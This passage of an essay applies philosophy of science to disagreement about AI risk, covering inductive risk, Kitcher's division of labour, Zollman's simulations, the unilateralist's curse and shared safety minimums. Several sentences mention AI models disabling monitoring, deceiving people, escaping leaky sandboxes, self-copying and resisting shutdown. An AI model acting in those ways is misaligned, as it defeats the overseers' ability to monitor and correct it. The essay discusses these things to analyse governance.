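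Heather Douglas, a philosopher of science, revived Rudner's side of the debate. In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* she opposes the view that values have no place in judging evidence. Her earlier paper *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) describes studies of whether dioxin, a toxic pollutant, causes cancer in rats. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat liver counted different numbers of tumours. Someone has to decide how to classify a borderline slide before anyone can calculate a probability, and missing a real tumour has different consequences from reporting a false one.

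AI researchers have borderline cases too, such as a model that disables a monitoring program during a test, perhaps to avoid oversight or perhaps by accident. Someone who thinks only that the chance of extinction is between 2% and 10% still has to choose a single number to answer ESPAI. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, argues that scientists who advise governments can't avoid value judgements, partly because of the form their advice has to take.

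Douglas thinks values may help decide how much evidence is enough, but must not replace evidence. Testers may count an ambiguous incident as a warning because ignoring a real warning would be disastrous, but they must not report a higher probability than they believe.

Jeffrey's advice is therefore a good rule for the final decision, but it can't remove values from the earlier work. Researchers can compensate by publishing the range of probabilities they find reasonable and explaining how they classified doubtful cases, so that people with different values can redo the calculation.

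### Who should set the acceptable risk?

Researchers know more than most people about what AI can do and which precautions might work. The public can also be bad at judging tiny risks. Its estimates of the chance of extinction, for example, vary enormously with the format of the question. These are reasons to listen to researchers about probabilities, but they don't show that researchers know better than anyone else how much future generations matter, or whether a richer world is worth a 4% chance of extinction.

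Researchers' values may also be unusual. In the surveys described earlier, they were much more hopeful about AI than the public was. Many also have careers that depend on AI. If researchers set the limit, they would be choosing a risk for billions of people who gain less from AI than they do.

The case against leaving the decision to companies is stronger. A company that builds a powerful system keeps much of the profit, while everyone shares the danger. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes Jason Matheny, who describes extinction risks as market failures because an individual who invests in reducing them gets no noticeable benefit. Jones makes the same criticism of AI companies and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research.

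This explains part of Jacob Coxon's anger at the companies he had worked for. Someone could think a 5% risk worth taking and still object that a few executives have taken it for everyone. Patients have a similar complaint if a surgeon performs a risky operation without asking them, even if they would have agreed to it.

Elected governments already limit the risks from aircraft and medicines, and they have a better claim than companies to decide for their citizens. But children and future people can't vote, and American voters can't consent for people in India or Nigeria, who would die in the same catastrophe. No world body has the authority to consent for everyone, so an agreement between governments is probably the closest we could get.

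Under such an agreement, researchers would estimate the risk and how much each precaution would reduce it. Governments would decide, after public debate, how much risk to accept and how much to pay. Like other citizens, researchers could still argue for a stricter or looser limit, provided they made clear which parts of their advice rested on evidence and which on their own values.

Even if everyone agreed that no AI system should add more than 0.1% to the chance of human extinction, governments would still have to decide whose estimate of the risk to use. Researchers' estimates of the total risk range from zero to far above that limit.

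## Is it better for researchers to disagree about the risk?

Researchers' estimates of the risk differ so widely that most of them must be wrong. Even so, some philosophers of science think a community can suffer when all its members weigh the evidence in the same way, because they will all back the same idea. If that idea turns out to be false, nobody will have worked on the alternative. On this view, a range of opinions about AI risk might be better than a single level of concern.

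### A hundred researchers and two approaches

*The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) illustrates the problem with a story about chemists who want to find the structure of a molecule. They can study X-ray photographs, or they can guess and build models from toy parts. Everyone agrees that X-rays give each chemist a better chance, so everyone uses X-rays. In the story, only model-building would have worked, so the chemists still haven't found the structure. They have no division of cognitive labour, which is the way a research community spreads its members over rival approaches.

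Suppose 100 researchers are trying to find a way to keep advanced AI under control. They have two approaches, A and B, and at most one can succeed. If n people work on an approach, its chance of success is 0.6(1−e^(−n/20)) for A and 0.3(1−e^(−n/20)) for B, where e is about 2.718. The part in brackets is zero when nobody works on an approach and rises towards 1 as people join, quickly at first and then more slowly, so A's chance can never exceed 60% and B's can never exceed 30%. Because A and B can't both succeed, we can add their chances to get the chance that one succeeds.

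| Researchers on A | Researchers on B | Chance that A works | Chance that B works | Chance that one of them works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 59.6% | 0% | 59.6% |
| 72 | 28 | 58.4% | 22.6% | 81.0% |
| 57 | 43 | 56.5% | 26.5% | 83.0% |
| 50 | 50 | 55.1% | 27.5% | 82.6% |
| 0 | 100 | 0% | 29.8% | 29.8% |

Splitting the group helps because each extra person on A adds less than the one before. The hundredth person on A adds only 0.02 percentage points to its chance of success, while the first person on B adds about 1.5. The best split is the one where one more person would add the same amount to either approach. Kitcher shows that this happens when n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂)/2k, where n is the number of researchers on A, N is the total number, p₁ and p₂ are the highest possible chances of success for A and B (0.6 and 0.3), k measures how quickly an approach benefits from extra people (1/20),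 and ln is the natural logarithm. This gives n = 56.9, so the best split is 57 people on A and 43 on B.

Splitting isn't always best. If there were only ten researchers, all of them should work on A, because it would still be far from crowded. Some approaches also need a critical mass of people to make progress. Kitcher considers a version in which progress is slow at first, then fast, then slow again as people join. In that case, if the whole community is barely enough to develop one approach fully, everyone should join the better one.

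With 100 researchers and the original formulas, however, it makes sense for at least one of them to try B unless it is about 150 times less promising than A. So a large field can reasonably have a few people pursue ideas that nearly everyone considers unlikely to work.

### Ambition can do the same job

If everyone prefers A, somebody has to persuade 43 people to work on B. Kitcher suggests that selfishness might be enough to make people switch. Suppose researchers care only about a prize for the person who solves the problem, and everyone working on the successful approach has an equal chance of being that person. With all 100 researchers on A, each has about a 0.6% chance of winning. The first one to switch to B would have about a 1.5% chance. People would keep switching until 72 were on A and 28 on B, when nobody could gain by moving. The community would then have an 81% chance of success,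 only two points below the best possible.

Real science has a similar incentive, because the first person to make a discovery gets nearly all the credit. Michael Strevens, in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), explains this custom as a way of distributing effort among research programmes so that society benefits as much as possible. Each researcher in a crowded programme has a smaller chance of being first, which makes a less promising one more attractive.

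But researchers also have to check whether a reported discovery is real, and credit for being first gives them little reason to do so. Felipe Romero argues in *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) that this custom systematically discourages people from repeating earlier studies. This matters for AI safety, where independent checks already seem to be rare. Competition for credit could spread safety researchers over many approaches and still leave everyone unsure which ones work.

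### Disagreement that lasts long enough

The philosopher Kevin Zollman used computer simulations to study what happens when researchers learn from one another's results. Each simulated researcher repeatedly picks one of two methods, sees how often it succeeds, and shares the results with some colleagues. One method succeeds 50% of the time and the other 49.9%. The researchers update their beliefs correctly and always use the method that currently looks better.

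Groups in which everyone saw everyone else's results settled on the better method less often than groups in which each researcher heard from only two others. An early run of bad luck could lead a fully connected group to abandon the better method, and then nobody collected the results that would have corrected the mistake. In a loosely connected group, somebody usually kept trying the better method.

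Stubborn researchers could protect a group in the same way. But when researchers were both very stubborn and poorly informed, many groups still hadn't agreed after 10,000 rounds. Zollman concluded that a community needs *transient* diversity, meaning disagreement that lasts long enough for a fair test and then ends. In *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, Paul Smaldino and his co-authors argue more generally that many things that help teams find better solutions, including personal habits and imperfect communication, work by preserving a variety of solutions for a while.

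Zollman's main historical example was research on stomach ulcers. In 1954 an American doctor, Palmer, reported finding no bacteria in the stomachs of 1,180 people, but his method was unsuitable for detecting the relevant kind. According to the usual story, his study persuaded researchers to give up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers, and the field lost 30 years before Robin Warren and Barry Marshall showed that they do.

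Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, tested this story by analysing English-language research from the decade before Palmer's paper. They found that researchers had already largely abandoned the bacterial theory. Attempts to reproduce early claims about particular bacteria had failed, and an operation that reduced stomach acid seemed to work. Radomski and colleagues also suspect that it would be hard to find another historical case in which too much communication misled a field. The simulations show how early agreement could do harm, but we don't have a good example of it happening.

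AI researchers may also be less likely to fall into this trap. In Zollman's simulations, a group learns about a method only if someone uses it. Some AI research is similar, since nobody will learn how often models deceive people unless someone tests for it. But researchers can learn about other evidence whatever they work on. Someone who had never studied loss of control could still read about the Hugging Face break-in.

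Exploring more options also delays agreement. Kitcher allows for this in a second model, about two rival theories. Suppose one theory has a 60% chance of being true and the other has 40%, and that if enough people work on the true theory, there is a 50% chance that they will overcome its remaining problems. Splitting the community is then better as long as settling the question later is worth at least 40% as much as having everyone back the true theory from the start. If it is worth less than that, everyone should back the more probable theory. Someone who expects dangerous AI within three years therefore has less reason to welcome a long debate than someone who expects it in thirty years.

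### Do diverse teams beat expert ones?

Lu Hong and Scott Page made a bolder claim in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). In their best-known simulation, agents searched for the highest number in a large ring of numbers. Each agent could jump ahead by only a few fixed distances, and when it got stuck, a teammate continued from there. Teams of randomly chosen agents found higher numbers than teams of the best individual agents. The best agents tended to use similar jumps, so they got stuck in the same places.

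People have used this result to defend diversity in universities, companies and democracies. In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, the mathematician Abigail Thompson calls the arguments "fundamentally flawed". Hong and Page also proved a theorem that assumes someone in the population can improve on any answer short of the best one. Given that assumption, it isn't surprising that a large and varied enough team finds the best answer.

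The simulation's result also depends on the kind of problem. Hong and Page filled their ring with random numbers, so success in one part of the search barely predicts success in the next. On smoother problems, where similar solutions are about equally good, teams of top performers can do better than diverse teams. Samuli Reijula and Jaakko Kuorikoski repeated the simulations in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models can't reliably show when.

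Even if Hong and Page were right, their result would be about people who use different methods. Two researchers who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% and 40% may use the same methods.

### Making the range of concerns public

O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London argue that diversity of concern among AI researchers "should be nurtured and made public". They cite the French sociologist Michel Callon, who argued in a 1993 lecture that societies should support science because it keeps producing new possibilities, while markets tend to settle on a few.

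Their case is partly about democracy. They think a few powerful people dominate the debate about AI with extreme promises and threats, which makes the public feel excluded. If people knew that researchers also worry about things like jobs, privacy and misinformation, they might find it easier to take part. The team also fears that companies will take over more of the research and keep more of it secret, making independent researchers harder to hear.

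Their survey gives some reason to think that a narrower field would overlook certain problems. About 2% of respondents in universities and research organisations named harm to the environment as their main worry, compared with roughly none in companies. Company researchers were more likely to name hype (7% against 4%) and jobs (9% against 7%). Women were twice as likely as men to name bias (8% against 4%). These differences are small, and someone who names one worry can care about others. But a government that consulted only company researchers would probably hear less about AI's use of energy and water.

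This argument supports variety in what researchers worry about more than in how much they worry. If one researcher studies engineered viruses and another studies deceptive models, together they will probably notice more dangers than two who both study deceptive models but disagree about whether the risk is 5% or 50%.

### Different work doesn't require different beliefs

All 100 researchers in the worked example agree that A is twice as promising as B, but 43 of them should still work on B. Kitcher distinguishes believing a theory from pursuing it. Someone who cares only about holding true beliefs has little reason to pursue the less likely theory, but pursuing it becomes reasonable once she thinks of herself as part of a community that needs somebody to try it.

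The same applies to AI safety. A hundred researchers could all put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and still divide up the work of inspecting models, containing them and protecting their weights from theft. They could also hold views ranging from 0 to 90% and all work on the same problem, such as making chatbots more polite. Funders can arrange a good division of labour by paying for some unpopular projects, without anyone having to change their mind about the risk.

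Disagreement can still be useful in practice, because people work harder on ideas they believe in. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force was strong enough to move continents. Alexander du Toit, a South African geologist, kept developing the theory of continental drift anyway, and Kitcher thinks geology benefited. A geologist who thought the theory was false and worked on it only for the funding might have given up.

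Critics also find mistakes that supporters miss. If everyone who studies deceptive behaviour in AI models expects to find it, they may be too quick to count an ambiguous result as deception. A sceptic has more reason to look for an ordinary explanation.

Both benefits require only a few determined people on each side. These benefits aren't evidence that the present range of estimates is about right, or that a field with more people at the extremes would learn faster. Researchers who think the danger is imaginary also tend to work on making AI more capable, so adding more of them wouldn't necessarily make safety research more varied.

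### When one mistake can harm everyone

In the models so far, researchers who choose the wrong approach waste their time, but a developer who wrongly decides that a dangerous AI system is safe could harm everyone.

Suppose five developers could each release the same dangerous system. They all want to do the right thing, but each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five judge it correctly is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so there is a 41% chance that at least one releases it. With twenty developers, that chance rises to 88%.

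*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this problem the unilateralist's curse. It can arise even when nobody is greedy and people's judgement is sound on average. For example, in 1859 a landowner called Thomas Austin released some European rabbits in Australia, thinking a few could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same and hadn't, but one release was enough, and rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

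Independent judgements increase the risk when any one developer can act alone, but reduce it when the developers combine them before acting. If the five held a vote and released the system only when at least three thought it safe, the chance of a wrong release would fall from 41% to about 0.9%. If one of them decided for the whole group, it would be 10%.

The opinions do have to be independent. If all five developers relied on the same test, and it was wrong 10% of the time, the chance of a wrong release would be 10% whether they voted or acted alone.

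Developers who can't hold a vote can still allow for the curse. Bostrom and colleagues advise each developer to imagine being the only one who wants to go ahead, because a developer in that position has probably overestimated the benefits. In one of their models, each of four people should act only if the benefit appears to exceed the harm by at least the size of a typical error.

Another of their proposals is to "comply in action, defy in thought". Someone who follows it can keep arguing that the system is safe, as long as she doesn't release it against the group's decision. In 1974, American biologists similarly agreed to stop certain genetic engineering experiments until they could discuss the dangers together, and they held off until the Asilomar meeting in 1975.

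A vote also raises the question of who should take part. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people lack the means to take a risky step only because they decided long ago that it was a bad idea. If only the leading AI companies voted on a release, the vote would leave out researchers who had refused to build such systems because they thought them too dangerous. It would also leave out nearly everyone a mistake would harm.

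The most common objection is that people who defied the majority have often been right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, though presumably most people with access to them thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record may not support their principle. But they reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that a little extra defiance may have stopped being useful now that scholars are less deferential than they used to be. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an internet forum post, emphasizes their concession about the historical record.

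The objection is much stronger for opinions than for AI systems. If a researcher publishes a mistaken argument that AI is safe, others can answer it, but if a company releases a system that can copy itself across the internet, the mistake may be impossible to undo. Publishing can also do harm, for example when it spreads instructions for making a virus. But the curse is no reason to withhold most arguments about AI risk.

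The curse can also prevent useful agreements. If a slowdown works only when every company joins, the least worried company can prevent it by refusing. If each of five companies has an independent 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a worthwhile agreement, the agreement fails 41% of the time.

### Can dissent do harm?

Open disagreement can make it harder to deal with a danger. Tobacco companies paid for research that made the link between smoking and lung disease look less certain. In *Climate Skepticism and the Manufacture of Doubt* (2015), Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner argue that some attacks on climate science have similarly held back knowledge, because scientists had to spend time answering poor objections and became afraid to state their conclusions as strongly as the evidence allowed.

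Biddle and Leuschner propose that dissent from a hypothesis is harmful when four conditions hold: wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would have severe consequences; the dissenting research breaks the field's established standards; the research protects producers from the costs of a false alarm at the expense of public safety; and those costs and the danger would fall mostly on different people.

Some of these conditions fit AI risk easily. If advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, wrongly dismissing the danger would be disastrous. Companies would bear much of the cost of a false alarm, while everyone would share the danger. But the condition about standards is hard to apply, because researchers haven't agreed on what would count as good evidence for or against an AI catastrophe. Yann LeCun's argument that language models won't lead to human-level AI is ordinary scientific dissent. A company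 that designed its safety tests so that its own models would pass would come much closer to the kind of dissent Biddle and Leuschner describe.

Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann reject this approach in *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018). They argue that nobody has found criteria that reliably separate harmful dissent from useful dissent. Researchers can disagree in good faith about which standards apply and how to balance the risks. If a field treats some dissent as illegitimate, honest critics may keep quiet to avoid the accusation. They also think people often resist a policy because of their values rather than because someone has misled them about the science. For that reason, they would rather make scientific institutions more trustworthy than suppress doubt.

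The history of AI research supports de Melo-Martín and Intemann here. At the time of the AAAI panel in 2009, the dissenters were the people who thought AI might escape human control. If the field had tried to discourage harmful dissent, it could easily have silenced them. Some worried researchers might now like to silence sceptics, but they can't be sure which view will look wrong in another 17 years.

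Researchers can oppose bad behaviour without deciding which opinions are harmful. Hiding unfavourable test results, concealing who paid for a study and threatening colleagues are wrong whatever someone thinks about AI risk.

### A shared minimum

One compromise is to require every developer to take certain basic precautions while researchers continue to disagree about everything else. Developers might have to let outsiders test a powerful system before release, protect it from theft, keep a reliable way to shut it down and report serious incidents. A researcher could publicly criticize these rules as excessive or far too weak, but a company couldn't ignore them just because its own staff felt optimistic.

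Suppose outside testers catch 80% of the cases in which a developer wrongly judges a dangerous system safe. Each developer's chance of releasing a dangerous system would fall from 10% to 2%, and the chance that at least one of five developers releases one would fall from 41% to under 10%. If one of the five refused to take part, the chance would be 17%. With twenty developers it would be 33% even if all of them took part, so outside testing alone wouldn't be enough if many companies could build such systems. These figures hold only if the testers' mistakes are independent.

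Some evidence suggests that researchers with very different views could accept basic precautions. In Field's survey, 43% of respondents thought people overstate the catastrophic risks of AI, but only 17% agreed that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time. People in industry rejected that statement more firmly than safety researchers did, with an average score of 1.86 out of 5 against 2.14, though both groups were small. In the London survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, two thirds of researchers wanted to hold the people who create AI systems responsible for those systems' effects. LeCun blames the Hugging Face break-in on leaky sandboxes, so he presumably would not object to more secure ones.

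Agreeing with a general statement is much easier than accepting a rule that delays your own product. Respondents didn't have to say how much testing they would pay for, or who should decide whether a system had passed. Rules could also fix the field's methods too early. Requiring everyone to use one approach to safety would recreate the problem of the chemists who all chose X-rays. This problem also weakens Stuart Russell's comparison with civil engineering. It would be safer to specify what a developer has to demonstrate and let researchers compete over how to do it.

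The hardest problem is how strict the minimum should be. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think nobody knows how to build superintelligence safely, so they would say any rule that allowed it was permitting a disaster. LeCun would see a rule strict enough to satisfy them as a ban on useful research. A minimum that both sides accept today would probably cover current systems and their immediate successors, and leave the question of superintelligence unresolved.

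Researchers who disagree about the risk might find it easier to agree in advance on what would trigger stricter rules. For example, developers could promise to stop training more capable models if a current one repeatedly resisted shutdown without being prompted to. Sceptics who are confident that this won't happen should expect the promise to restrict developers very little.
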